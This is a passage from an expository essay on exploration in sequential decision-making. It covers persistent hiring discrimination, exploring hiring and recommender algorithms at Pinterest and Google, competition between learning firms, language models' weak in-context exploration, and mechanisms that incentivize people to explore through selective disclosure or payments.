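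Firms that underestimate a majority group correct the mistake quickly because they keep hiring from it, but the same mistake about a minority can last for a very long time. Suppose each firm has ten candidates, nine from the majority and one from the minority, and both groups are equally skilled. If the firm's predictions for both groups follow the same normal distribution, it hires the minority candidate 10% of the time. If it underestimates minority candidates by one standard deviation, this falls to about 1.5%. If it instead underestimates majority candidates by the same amount, it still hires one of them about 66% of the time, because the best of the nine often looks better than the one minority candidate.

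Komiyama and Noda's model shows that discrimination could persist even when no firm is prejudiced, but it doesn't show that this is usual. In practice, prejudice and discrimination can reinforce each other. Denrell has used the hot stove effect to explain both discrimination and people's preference for their own group. After a bad first impression, people can often avoid members of other groups. They keep meeting members of their own group at home or at work, so they have chances to revise the impression. This fits a 2003 study by Plant and Devine, cited by Fazio and colleagues, in which people who expected to feel anxious about meeting a Black partner were less likely to come back for the meeting.

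### A hiring algorithm that explores

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) compared greedy and exploring algorithms using 88,666 job applications to a large American company. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants after reading their résumés, and about a tenth of those they interviewed got a job. The researchers trained a model on applications from 2016 and 2017 to predict whether the company would hire someone after an interview. They used two versions of it to choose among people who applied over the next 16 months.

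The greedy version picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of success. The exploring version, a form of UCB, added a bonus for applicants whose characteristics were unusual in the data so far. Both updated their predictions after every 100 applicants and chose the same number of people as the recruiters had. The table shows the results.

| Who chooses | Interviewees the company would hire | Interviewees who are Black or Hispanic | Interviewees who are women |
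|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 34% |
| Greedy algorithm | 32% | 4.2% | 41% |
| Exploring algorithm | 27% | 24.3% | 38% |

The hiring rates for the algorithms are estimates, because some of the applicants they chose were never interviewed. Li and colleagues inferred how those applicants would have done from similar applicants whom the recruiters did interview. The estimates could be wrong if recruiters noticed strengths that the data don't record. But the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the people chosen by strict recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones. If recruiters could spot such strengths, the strict ones should have had better results.

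Li and colleagues emphasise that the exploring algorithm beat the recruiters on both hiring and diversity. But most of the improvement in hiring can't be due to exploration, because the greedy algorithm improved it even more. The recruiters seem to have been poor at predicting who would succeed. Compared with the greedy algorithm, exploration appears to have lowered the hiring rate by about five percentage points over these 16 months, though the difference is uncertain. When each algorithm picked its top half of the applicants who had real interviews, the company hired 10.7% of those whom only the exploring algorithm chose and 8.2% of those whom only the greedy one chose, a difference that Li and colleagues do not find significant.

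The effect on who gets an interview is much clearer. Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of applicants. Their share of the applicants chosen by the greedy algorithm was roughly a third of that, and their share of those chosen by the exploring algorithm was almost twice that. The exploring algorithm was not told to increase diversity. It gave Black and Hispanic applicants only slightly larger bonuses on average, partly because there were fewer of them and partly because other things about them were unusual. When the researchers hid race, ethnicity and gender from the algorithm, the Black and Hispanic share fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' 9.4%.

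The real data can't show whether the greedy algorithm got stuck on a mistaken prediction. Neither algorithm showed signs of learning during the 16 months, and both could learn only from applicants whom the recruiters had also interviewed. If an algorithm selected 50 theatre graduates and the recruiters had interviewed five of them, it received five results. The greedy algorithm's hiring rate seemed to decline over time until the two algorithms' rates were level, but the estimates are too noisy to say much about this.

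Li and colleagues therefore simulated a case in which Black applicants gradually became stronger, until the company would have hired every one of them. The exploring algorithm detected the change quickly and soon selected almost only Black applicants. The greedy one detected it much later because it had selected so few of them for interviews, but it did eventually catch up, so its learning was slow rather than permanently blocked. The delay was longest for the groups that the algorithms were least likely to choose at the start.

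The measure of success is also weak because it counts an applicant as good if the company's managers would hire them. If the managers are prejudiced, both algorithms learn to predict their prejudice, and more exploration wouldn't correct that. The researchers had job performance ratings for only a few hundred employees, too few to train a separate model. In that group, people with high scores from the algorithms tended to do at least as well as others, while those the recruiters would have favoured tended to get worse ratings.

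Some evidence comes from policies that made employers explore for a while. Li and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Conrad Miller, which found that temporary affirmative action led to lasting gains in minority representation, and a 1990 study by Warren Whatley, which found something similar about the racial integration of firms after the First World War. If employers had avoided Black workers only out of dislike, they would probably have returned to their old habits once the pressure ended. The lasting gains suggest that employers had been wrong about these workers and learned from hiring them. Other explanations are possible, since working together may also reduce dislike, and new employees may recommend their friends for later jobs.

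## What follows for a system that serves many users in sequence?

A system that chooses for its users can get stuck on an inferior option, like a crowd of greedy diners, and the usual performance checks won't reveal it. Unlike the diners, though, its operator can try neglected options on a small share of users. When there are many users, this usually does far less harm than the mistakes it prevents.

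### Systems that choose and systems that only show results

A review site shows past results and leaves the choice to its users. If they all avoid a good restaurant, the site's operator can only try to persuade someone to go there. A news feed, a hospital's triage rule or an automated adviser makes the choice itself, so its operator can build exploration into the system. Many services are in between. An online shop, for example, lets customers choose but decides which products they see first.

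Central control can also make things worse. If every nurse follows a triage rule exactly, nobody makes the accidental or unusual choices that can eventually correct a crowd's mistake.

A shared system also gives all its users the same outcome, good or bad. Suppose 100 towns each have branches of the same two restaurant chains, start with one review of each chain and learn separately. About 36 of the towns settle on the worse chain, and anyone who compares the towns can see the difference. If one app chooses for all 100 towns, they all end up at the worse chain with probability 0.36, and then there is no town at the better chain to compare them with.

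### Why the error doesn't show in the records

Suppose an app recommends one of two exercise programmes for back pain. Programme A helps six users in ten, and programme B helps five in ten. Before the launch, a different person tries each programme, and only the person on B gets better. A greedy app then recommends B to everyone.

After 100,000 users, the app's estimate for B is about 0.50, with a standard error of 0.0016. Its estimate for A is still 0, based on one person. The operator can check the estimate for B against a huge number of outcomes and will find it very accurate, but has no further data on A to check that estimate against.

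Most routine checks miss this problem too. The app predicts that half its users will improve, and half do. If the operator sets aside a tenth of the records to test the predictions on, those records are about B too. The success rate stays steady from month to month. Retraining on the latest data only makes the estimate for B more precise. Even a randomised comparison between the app and a new version finds no difference if both versions learned from the same records, because both recommend B.

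Statisticians can sometimes use one system's records to estimate how well a different system would do. They divide each outcome by the probability that the old system would make that choice:

estimated success rate of A = (1/n) · (sum of outcome / probability of getting A, over the users who got A)

Here n is the total number of users, and a success counts as 1. If the app gives A to a random 1% of users, each of their successes counts 100 times, to stand in for the users who got B. If the app never recommends A, the sum is empty and the formula is useless, however many records there are. *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses weights of this kind to train a recommender on the records of an earlier one.

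A large recommender can usually make predictions about an item from similar ones, so the problem is milder, but it still arises. Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PinEqualizer*, describe a case at Pinterest, an image-sharing and search service with over half a billion users. Its ranking models tended to predict too little engagement for new content and too much for old content, so users saw less of the new content. That left even less data on it for training the next model. Gudmundsson and colleagues say that when the predictions are much too low, neither reweighting the records nor repeating the scarce ones is enough.

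Some of the error had causes that the engineers could fix without exploring. The models relied heavily on how many people had already engaged with an item, so the engineers randomly hid this information during training to make the models use the item's content. Some other data about new items took time to compute, and using a default value in the meantime lowered the items' scores. Using random values from the typical range worked better.

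The records can at least show which options a system isn't trying. Pinterest selects content in several stages, and an item that drops out at any of them gets no data. Its engineers compared the share of new content that entered each stage with the share that survived it. On one part of the service, most new content dropped out at the final ranking, while in search the trouble began earlier, when the system collects candidates. This comparison shows where options drop out but can't show whether they were any good.

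### What random traffic reveals

Suppose the back-pain app chooses by coin toss for 1% of its 100,000 users. About 500 of them get each programme, and on average 300 improve on A and 250 on B. The expected difference in improvement rates is 10 percentage points, about three times its standard error, so the app would probably detect it.

If the app was stuck on B, the experiment adds about 50 successes on average, because 500 users get A, the better programme, instead. It loses about 50 successes only if the app was already recommending A.

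The coin toss matters because people who get an unpopular option for a particular reason may differ from everyone else. If doctors moved patients to A only after B had failed, A would get the patients who are hardest to treat and could look worse than B even though it is better. A coin toss gives both programmes the same mix of patients, apart from chance differences. It also gives every choice a known probability, which the reweighting formula requires.

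### What it costs with 100,000 users

With a single early result for each programme, the greedy app gets stuck on the worse one with probability at least 0.29. That lower limit already implies an expected loss of

0.29 × 0.1 × 100,000 = 2,900 successes

and the full probability of about 0.36 brings it to 3,600.

Now suppose the operator first tests each programme on 1,000 users and then gives everyone else the one that did better. The 1,000 users who get B during the test have, on average, 100 fewer successes than they would have had with A, or 0.1 per user. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.022, so B comes out ahead only if chance shifts the result by at least 4.5 standard errors, which has a probability of about three in a million.

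The table compares tests of different sizes. In the third column the operator fixes the choice after the test, and in the fourth the app keeps choosing greedily and updating its averages. The figures come from a normal approximation, which is rough for the smallest test.

| Test users for each programme | Chance that B looks better after the test | Expected loss if the choice is then fixed | Expected loss if the app then chooses greedily |
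|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 | 3,300 | 2,100 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 770 | 130 |
| 500 | 0.0007 | 57 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.000003 | 100 | 100 |

A test of 1,000 users per programme is larger than this gap requires, but testing too many users adds much less to the loss than testing too few. Greedy choice also does quite well after a moderate test, because later results correct many of the cases in which B is ahead by luck. Much of the loss of 3,600 therefore comes from starting with almost no data.

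But the operator doesn't know the gap in advance. If the success rates were 0.51 and 0.49, a test on 1,000 users each would still pick the wrong programme about 19% of the time. The expected loss would be about 380 successes, mostly because of those wrong picks. With an algorithm that adjusts how much it explores as results come in, the operator doesn't have to guess the right test size. For the original gap of 0.1, the standard guarantee for UCB1 limits the expected loss over 100,000 users to about 920 successes, and the actual loss may be well below that.

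Exploration can be worthwhile for much smaller services. With 1,000 users in total, the greedy app loses roughly 36 successes on average. Testing each programme on 50 people and then using the one that did best for everyone else loses about 19.

### Field tests are hard to design

In an ordinary A/B test of exploration, one random group of users gets a recommender that explores and another gets a greedy one. If both recommenders learn from the same records, the greedy one can show its users the good videos that the exploring group discovers, without first showing them the bad ones that group tried. Exploration therefore often appears to have no effect on engagement in such tests, or even to reduce it, although everyone may benefit from it in the long run.

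Researchers at Google proposed splitting the content as well as the users, so that each group's recommender learns only about its own share. Gudmundsson and colleagues decided against this for Pinterest. A test on 5% of users would limit them to 5% of the content, which would make the service worse for them and make it hard to measure how exploration affects users who can see everything. Splitting several collections of images, videos and products consistently would also take a lot of resources. They still accept the Google work as good evidence that people engage more when a recommender has explored more of its content.

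### Exploring one person's interests

Chen and colleagues tested a kind of exploration that can benefit the same user who bears the cost. Their recommender, on a Google platform with billions of users, picks a few hundred candidates out of ten million items, and a separate system ranks them. They tried three changes:

- making the choices more varied in general;
- giving the recommender four times the usual reward in training when a user enjoyed an item on a topic they hadn't engaged with in the past week;
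- adding a label to the user's history that marks such discoveries, so that the recommender can follow them up.

More variety alone didn't significantly improve users' overall enjoyment, and a stronger version made the results slightly worse. Rewarding discoveries improved enjoyment significantly in a six-week test. Users engaged with more topics than the comparison group, and the difference grew during the test. The label brought a further improvement in a two-week test, in which users returned on more days and more occasional users became regular ones. Chen and colleagues call these gains significant but give no percentages in the text.

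When tested on past records in this experiment, the recommender with the extra reward was about 10% less accurate than the old one at predicting what people would engage with. A company that relied on this test would have rejected a change that users turned out to like.

The existing recommender already picked some of its items at random, so the test isn't a comparison with purely greedy choice. What the recommender explored also mattered. When the researchers rewarded discoveries of new content providers instead of new topics, overall enjoyment didn't change.

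### Exploring new content

Pinterest measured the value of new content with a long experiment. One group of users saw only content that existed before the experiment began. The other group also saw newer content, but engineers randomly removed enough material to keep the two collections the same size. The difference in use between the groups shows how much the new content adds.

New content raised the number of successful sessions (visits that meet Pinterest's own definition of success) by more in 2025 than in 2024. The increase was 24% larger in North America and 49% larger in other countries. For example, if new content raised sessions by 3% in 2024, a 24% larger increase would be about 3.7%. The effect was greatest for shopping, where new content raised the number of sessions by 18.5% in 2025.

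Gudmundsson and colleagues conclude that better long-term user retention outweighs the short-term losses from exploration. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because it compares having new content with having none, and a greedy recommender could also show some new content when its predictions for that content were high enough. The growth from 2024 to 2025 may also have other causes, such as better products from merchants or the engineers' corrections to the models' predictions during the same period.

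Separate tests on one part of the service come closer to isolating exploration. There the engineers added a bonus to each item's score,

α / √(1 + β · number of times shown)

where α sets the size of the bonus and β sets how fast it shrinks. This increased engagement with little-explored content by about 3%. A more elaborate bonus, which also considers how unusual an item's features are, added about 5% more. Since the bonus makes the system show more of this content, some increase is almost inevitable. The engineers required that overall engagement not suffer much, but they don't report that the bonus raised it.

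Unlike the bonus in UCB1, the simple bonus doesn't grow while the system isn't showing an item, so an item with an unlucky start can still disappear permanently. A company with billions of items may reasonably accept this, since it needs enough good content, not necessarily the best.

*Item Level Exploration Traffic Allocation in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Google that reserves some traffic for which only new items compete. A model predicts how much exposure each item needs to become "discoverable", meaning that the main recommender will later show it at least a set number of times. Items that will probably succeed get just enough exposure, and borderline ones get the maximum. Unpromising items still get some, because the prediction could be wrong.

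Wang and colleagues report that the system works in production and improved key measures, but they don't say by how much. Their definition of success also depends on the main recommender. If that recommender still underestimates a certain kind of item after the trial, the model will learn that such items aren't worth exploring.

### Who bears the cost?

*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) describes exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one.

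At first, this loss is often tiny. The first person in the back-pain test gets a programme by coin toss and improves with probability 0.55. The greedy app would have raised that probability only to 0.555, because it has just one earlier result for each programme.

A test of fixed size is hardest to justify to the people who join it last, because the evidence is strongest by then. After 900 people have tried each programme, the operator can be almost certain that A is better, but the next person in the test still has only a 0.55 chance of improving, compared with 0.6 on A. Thompson sampling reduces this problem by giving fewer people the worse option as the evidence against it grows.

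The fairness of the arrangement also depends on whether people come back. Someone who reads a news feed every day gets some poor recommendations but also benefits from what the feed learned from others. A patient who goes to an emergency department once may get a worse treatment for the sake of learning and nothing in return. Deliberate exploration can still be needed when people return, since Banihashem and colleagues found that groups can get stuck even when each person makes several choices. An operator could also concentrate the exploration on one group, for example by testing everything on users who don't pay.

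### When one group's data harms another

Having more users, and therefore more data, doesn't always help everybody, as an example from Raghavan and colleagues shows. A navigation service sends drivers to the same destination over one of two bridges, and it doesn't know which is faster. Of a million drivers, 950,000 belong to a majority who can reach only the top bridge. The minority consists of 47,500 drivers who can reach only the bottom bridge and 2,500 who can use either, and these 2,500 are the only drivers for whom the service has a real choice.

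Suppose the service uses LinUCB, an algorithm that, like UCB1, gives a larger bonus to options with less data. The majority provides so much data on the top bridge that the bottom one has the larger bonus, and the service tends to send the 2,500 drivers there to learn more. If the top bridge is faster, this slows those drivers down. Without the majority, most of the data would be about the bottom bridge, and the service would correctly send them over the top one.

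If the bottom bridge is faster, the majority's presence helps instead. Raghavan and colleagues prove that the minority's regret stays below a constant in the favourable case and grows like √T in the unfavourable one, where T is the total number of drivers. No algorithm can always come close to the better of the two arrangements, because the two bridges are too similar to tell apart soon enough.

The harm in this example is very small. The bridges differ by only 1/√T, which for a million drivers is 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if all 2,500 drivers take the wrong bridge, they lose 2.5 points in total. The theorem is useful mainly because it refutes the idea that extra data can never hurt a group. It doesn't show that real services do much harm this way.

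The harm also depends on the drivers' options varying so little. Raghavan and colleagues prove that if the features of the options vary enough from user to user, a greedy algorithm does nearly as well for the minority as any other algorithm, whether or not the majority is present.

### Competition can punish exploration

A firm that explores may lose users before it can use what it learns. *Competing bandits* (Mansour, Slivkins and Wu, 2017) introduced a model of this problem, and *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) presents the model's theorems with simulations. In the model, two firms face the same bandit problem. Each user picks a firm, the firm picks an option for that user, and only that firm sees the result. The firms commit to their algorithms in advance and want as many users as possible.

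In the harshest version, users know both algorithms and always go to the firm from which they expect the better result, however small the difference. They don't see how earlier users fared. Suppose both firms are greedy at first, but one plans to start exploring at some point. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Until that point, both firms learn equally well. When one explores, its user expects a worse result than a greedy firm with the same data would give.
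2. The next user who could be affected therefore goes to the greedy firm.
3. The greedy firm gets another result to learn from, so the quality that users expect from it can't fall. The exploring firm gets no data and can't improve.
4. Every later user faces the same comparison and makes the same choice.

The exploring firm never gets another customer, although its algorithm would have been much better in the long run. Each firm therefore does at least as well with greedy choice as with any alternative, whatever the other firm does, and the only equilibrium is for both to be greedy. Both firms then expose users to the learning failures described earlier.

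This depends on users who leave a firm over the slightest difference in quality. If a small share of users pick a firm at random, the exploring firm keeps learning and, if its algorithm is sufficiently better, eventually attracts all the users who compare firms. But a rival can beat an exploring algorithm by copying it and mixing in some greedy choices. When users respond more gradually to differences in quality, better algorithms win under weaker conditions.

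The simulations use a more realistic version in which users compare the average result of each firm's last 100 customers. There are ten options and 2,000 users, and each firm has some customers to learn from before the competition starts. The table shows the average market share of a firm that uses Thompson sampling when it competes with a greedy firm, with margins of error of two or three percentage points.

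| Success rates of the ten options | 20 earlier customers each | 250 earlier customers each | 500 earlier customers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often close to 0 or 1 | 31% | 72% | 75% |
| Spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75 | 44% | 52% | 58% |
| One at 0.7, the others at 0.5 | 68% | 62% | 65% |

With 20 earlier customers, a firm knows very little about ten options. If some of them are terrible, trying them drives customers away, which leaves the firm with less data to help it recover. Aridor and colleagues call this a "death spiral". In the bottom row, no option is much worse than the rest, so exploration does little harm and Thompson sampling wins from the start. With 250 earlier customers, it wins or is slightly ahead in every row.

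Competition seems most likely to discourage exploration among new firms in markets where bad experiences are severe. A firm that enters first has time to explore before a rival arrives, and in the simulations it has more reason to choose an advanced algorithm. A late entrant more often does better with a greedy one.

A monopolist that cares about its users' results can learn faster than two firms that divide the data between them. But a monopolist that cares only about its number of users has no reason to improve, since its users have nowhere else to go, so a monopoly is not necessarily better for them.

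The model leaves out prices and firms' reactions to each other. Real firms can also explore on so little of their traffic that few customers notice. Pinterest and Google both explore despite strong competition. This fits the milder versions of the model, because people rarely abandon a service over one dull video.

### Do language models explore?

A language model can make repeated choices without running a bandit algorithm. The prompt lists the earlier choices and their results, and the model picks the next option. In 2024 Akshay Krishnamurthy, Keegan Harris and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 this way in *Can large language models explore in-context?* In their harder problem, the model chose 100 times among five buttons, one of which paid off 60% of the time and each of the others 40%.

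Most combinations of model and prompt failed. In many runs the model stopped pressing the best button early on and never went back to it, much like the greedy diners. In others it pressed all the buttons about equally often throughout. The only combination that worked well used GPT-4 with a prompt that encouraged exploration, asked for step-by-step reasoning and gave each button's average and number of trials instead of the full record.

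In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Thomas Schmied and colleagues found that Google's Gemma 2 models also settled too early on options that had done well so far. The models often worked out correctly what an exploring rule would do but chose the greedy option anyway, so explaining the rule wasn't enough. Further training with rewards for good choices made them explore more.

All these models are far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would choose. An operator can use a few lines of ordinary code to run Thompson sampling while the language model handles the conversation, rather than rely on the model's own tendency to explore. If the code also records the probability of each choice, the operator can later use the data to estimate how well other rules would have done.

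## How can individuals be brought to explore for those who come later?

A platform can get self-interested people to explore by telling them less than it knows or by paying them. Either method can work on people who would never explore if they could read every review.

A restaurant app collects everyone's results but can't choose for anyone. Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"*, asked what such an app should tell each visitor. One of their examples is Waze, a navigation app that needs data from drivers on every route to give good directions. Its president admitted that it sometimes sends a driver along a route because it has no information about that route.

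### An example with fixed payoffs

Suppose there are two options, each with a fixed payoff that nobody knows at first. Option 1 pays either 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, so it is worth 0.5 on average. Option 2 pays 1 with probability 0.45 and otherwise 0, so it is worth 0.45 on average. Visitors know these probabilities, their own place in line, and the app's rule, but they see only the app's recommendation, not the earlier results.

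The first visitor takes option 1. If the reward was 0.2, the app recommends option 2 to the second visitor. If it was 0.8, the app recommends option 2 with probability p and option 1 otherwise.

A second visitor who hears "option 2" doesn't know what option 1 paid. If it paid 0.2, she gains 0.25 on average by following the recommendation, and if it paid 0.8, she loses 0.35. Following is rational as long as

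0.5 × 0.25 ≥ 0.5 × p × 0.35

which means that p is at most 0.125/0.175, or about 0.71. If the app recommends option 1, she knows that it paid 0.8 and is happy to take it.

With full disclosure, nobody would try option 2 after option 1 had paid 0.8, even though option 2 might pay 1. The app gets the second visitor to try it 71% of the time, not counting later visitors.

The third visitor is easier to persuade, because the app may already have a record showing that option 2 is better. If nobody has tried option 2 yet, the app can always send the third visitor there. This lowers the third visitor's expected payoff by 0.05, but recommending option 2 when the record shows it is better raises that payoff by 0.21. From the fourth visitor on, the app has both payoffs on record and recommends the option with the higher one. The table shows the expected payoffs when p is as high as possible.

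| What visitors learn | First visitor | Second visitor | Third visitor | Each later visitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All earlier results | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Only a recommendation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.725 |

Compared with full disclosure, the recommendations lower the combined payoff of the second and third visitors by about 0.14 and raise each later visitor's payoff by 0.045, so the total payoff is higher for any group of seven or more.

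### The best rule for a long line

Kremer and colleagues find the best rule for two options whose fixed payoffs can take any value in a range. Each visitor after the first has a threshold, and the thresholds rise from one visitor to the next. A visitor is the first to try option 2 if option 1's payoff lies between the previous visitor's threshold and their own. The app therefore explores soonest when option 1's payoff is low, because trying option 2 then loses the least.

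In their example, option 1 pays anything from −1 to 5 and option 2 anything from −5 to 5, with all values equally likely. Under full disclosure, the second visitor tries option 2 only if option 1 paid less than 0. The app can raise this threshold to 1, because payoffs between −1 and 1 average 0, which is also the average for option 2. The third visitor's threshold is 2.46, and by the sixth visitor the app can explore whatever option 1 paid. (Kremer and colleagues give 3.23 for the third visitor and finish with the fourth, because their calculation leaves out the chance that option 2 turned out to be worse.)

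The number of visitors who might have to explore doesn't grow with the total number of visitors, T. The average loss per visitor therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/T, measured against what a planner who could choose for everyone would achieve.

People are easier to persuade to explore if they don't know their place in line. Someone who is equally likely to be anywhere in it prefers the rule with the highest average payoff, which is also what the app is designed to maximize, so their aims no longer conflict. If drivers know only whether they are travelling before, during or after the rush hour, the best rule is to have only the first driver in each period explore.

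### When the app has nothing to reveal

In the earlier town example, everyone knows that the old restaurant pleases half its diners, and that the new one has a 0.4 probability of pleasing everyone and a 0.6 probability of pleasing no one. Until someone tries the new restaurant, the app has no information that its users lack, so no recommendation it makes can change their minds.

*The Price of Incentivizing Exploration* (Sellke and Slivkins, 2020) gives the general condition for options with independent priors. An app can get people to try an option only if each of the others has some chance of turning out worse than that option's prior average. The old restaurant cannot turn out worse than 0.4.

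*Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning* (Che and Hörner, 2017) shows that the app can solve this by doing some research of its own. Suppose it sends a critic to the new restaurant. If the restaurant is good, the critic recognises this with probability 0.2. In all other cases, the critic has nothing to report. The app always recommends the restaurant if the critic liked it. If there is no report, the app still recommends the restaurant with probability α. Che and Hörner call recommendations made without a report "spam".

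Going to the new restaurant gains 0.5 if it is good and loses 0.5 if it is bad. Visitors therefore follow the recommendation if the restaurant is at least as likely to be good as bad when they hear it:

0.4 × (0.2 + 0.8α) ≥ 0.6α

α can therefore be at most 0.29. If the app always recommended the restaurant, the recommendation would carry no information and nobody would follow it.

If one dinner reveals the truth, the app can explore more with later visitors. When nobody has gone yet, it can send the second visitor with probability 0.86 and the third with certainty, because each knows that the app has had more chances to find out. Che and Hörner's best rule also starts with very little spam just after a product's release, then increases it, and stops if the continued lack of good news makes the product look too unpromising.

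Sending too much spam makes a platform less credible. Che and Hörner mention a lawsuit alleging that LinkedIn took email addresses from users' address books and sent people repeated invitations, which LinkedIn settled for $13 million. According to *Optimal Design for Social Learning*, Microsoft's summary of a talk by Hörner, full transparency rather than secrecy may be best if people can choose when to ask for a recommendation, or if the platform can't see how much trying the product costs them.

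### Hiding exploration when outcomes vary

If the quality of a restaurant's dinners varies, one trial isn't enough, so the app has to keep exploring. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) describes a way to hide each trial among many ordinary recommendations. In a simple version, the app randomly picks one visitor from every group of L and sends that person to the less popular option. It sends the others to whichever option looks better in its data.

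Suppose that option 2 is worse by 0.1 under the prior, but there is a 10% chance that the app's data favours it, by 0.2 on average. A visitor who hears "option 2" could be the one explorer or one of the L − 1 others. Following is rational if

(L − 1) × 0.1 × 0.2 ≥ 0.1

so L must be at least 6, and one visitor in six can explore. The choice of explorer must not depend on earlier results, since it would then give visitors a clue about them.

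Mansour and colleagues use this idea to adapt any bandit algorithm so that self-interested people will follow its recommendations. The adaptation raises regret, averaged over the prior, by at most a constant factor. They also design an algorithm whose regret, apart from a fixed start-up loss, grows with T at the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. The start-up loss depends on the prior and can be arbitrarily large even with two options.

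### When people will accept Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling recommends each option with the probability that it is the best, given the data. Sellke and Slivkins show that people will follow these recommendations once the app has enough initial samples of every option. For any two options i and j, the argument uses the quantity

E[(estimated mean of i − estimated mean of j) × probability that i is best]

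where the estimates and the probability depend on the app's data. A visitor who hears "option i" has no reason to switch to j if this is zero or more. With no data, it is negative if i has the lower prior average. With perfect data, it is positive, because the app recommends i only when i really is best. Sellke and Slivkins prove that the quantity never falls as data accumulates. If all the options have the same prior average, it starts at zero, so people will follow Thompson sampling from the first visitor.

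A sufficient number of initial samples of each option is of the order

(1/ε²) · log(1/δ)

Here ε is the smallest value of E[max(μᵢ − μⱼ, 0)] across all pairs of different options, and δ is the smallest prior probability that an option is best. The app must set the time of its switch to Thompson sampling in advance, because the timing could otherwise reveal what it has learned.

Collecting these samples can take a very long time if people have strong opinions. For two options, Sellke and Slivkins's lower bound follows from the fact that everyone who goes to option 2 must expect at least to break even. The best the app can do is send all T visitors there if it is better and only one if it is worse. This gives

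T ≥ E[max(μ₁ − μ₂, 0)] / E[max(μ₂ − μ₁, 0)]

If people think there is one chance in a thousand that option 2 is better, and the possible gain and loss are equal, the app needs at least 999 visitors to guarantee one trial of that option.

The start-up time typically grows polynomially with the number of options but exponentially with the strength of people's beliefs. Sellke and Slivkins's algorithm speeds up because each trial gives the app more private information to justify the next. *Geometry Meets Incentives* (2025) uses a similar start-up phase, followed by Thompson sampling, for problems with linear contexts.

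### Showing people some of the reviews

People may not want to follow a recommendation that comes without reasons. In *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (2018), Immorlica, Mao and colleagues propose showing each visitor only some of the real reviews. The app decides whose reviews each visitor will see before anyone arrives, so it can't pick reviews that favour one restaurant. Anyone who sees a person's review also sees every review that person saw, so they don't have to guess why that person made their choice.

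The simplest version divides early visitors into separate focus groups and shows each person only the earlier reviews from their own group. This makes use of learning failures. In the earlier example, about 36 of the 100 towns that learned separately settled on the worse restaurant chain, so the towns' combined reviews contain plenty of data on both chains. The app can show all these reviews to everyone who comes later.

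The groups have to be independent. Like the royal family described earlier, a few celebrities whose reviews everyone can see could put every group off the better option. Late reviews can also keep a group from exploring. If many early visitors choose the same restaurant before seeing each other's reviews, their group may become too sure of it to try the other one.

With focus groups alone, regret is of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Immorlica and colleagues add intermediate groups, each of which sees the results of only some focus groups. If one option is much better, all the intermediate groups choose it. If the two are close, different groups prefer different options by chance, which produces more data on both. For two options, one intermediate level reduces regret to order T^(4/7), and many levels reduce it to order √T, again up to logarithmic factors.

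These results concern extremely large crowds. With the group sizes in the T^(4/7) theorem, the intermediate groups alone would contain more than T people unless T exceeds about 10²⁴. Smaller groups might work in practice, but Immorlica and colleagues simulated only the focus groups.

The paper also allows people's habits to vary less than its description of "flexible" behaviour suggests. Once a restaurant has enough reviews, each person's valuation must lie within 1/(16√n) of its average, where n is the number of reviews. For 25 reviews that is ±0.0125, compared with ±0.2 for the η-confident agents with η = 1 described earlier.

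### Paying people to explore

In the example with fixed payoffs, a second visitor who knows that option 1 paid 0.8 would want at least 0.35 to try option 2. Option 1 pays 0.8 half the time, so the app would pay her 0.175 on average. If the app keeps the result secret, it can get her to try option 2 in every case by paying 0.05, the difference between the two prior averages. Kremer and colleagues conclude that an app with a limited budget should spend all of it on the second visitor and leave its recommendations to everyone else unchanged.

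Peter Frazier, David Kempe, Jon Kleinberg and Robert Kleinberg studied payments under full disclosure in 2014. Rewards and payments count for less the later they come, with discount factor γ. They compared the results with the best total reward that a planner could get by choosing for everyone. If payments are at most a share b of that total, the share ρ of it that the planner can guarantee on every problem satisfies, at the limit,

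√b + √(1 − ρ) = √γ

With γ = 0.9, greedy choice without payments guarantees only 10% of the best total. Payments worth 6% of the best total raise that guarantee to about 50%, and payments worth 40% raise it to 90%. These figures are for the worst case, so much smaller payments will often be enough.

Mansour and colleagues point out that paying people to explore can affect who does it. Paying patients to join a medical trial may attract mainly poorer people, and discounts attract customers who care most about price, so the results may not apply to everyone else. A payment also doesn't fully make up for a harmful treatment.

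### What if people know more, or disagree?

In the previous example, visitors heard about earlier results only from the app. Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro (2026), in *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information*, consider people who may also hear about them elsewhere. In one of their examples, each visitor has a 50% chance of privately seeing all earlier results. If option 1 paid well, visitors who see those results refuse to try option 2. If the app may only make recommendations that everyone would follow, it therefore never explores, and regret grows linearly with the number of visitors.

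This is partly because everyone is required to want to follow the app's recommendations. In the example with fixed payoffs, a second visitor who had heard nothing would still go to option 2, so the app would explore half as often but wouldn't have to stop. Chakarov and colleagues drop the requirement and assume only that people avoid options that are clearly inferior given what they know. The app can then learn which option is best in their example too, but they also construct cases in which no policy works.

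Visitors may also disagree about how good the options are likely to be. Mansour and colleagues allow some disagreement, but the app still needs to know roughly what people believe. *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth, 2026) removes this requirement by assuming that people are unsure of their place in line. Its algorithms have low swap regret, which means that over all the times an algorithm recommended a particular option, no other option would have done much better on average. Someone who could have arrived at any of those times therefore has little to gain by choosing differently, whatever they believe about the options.

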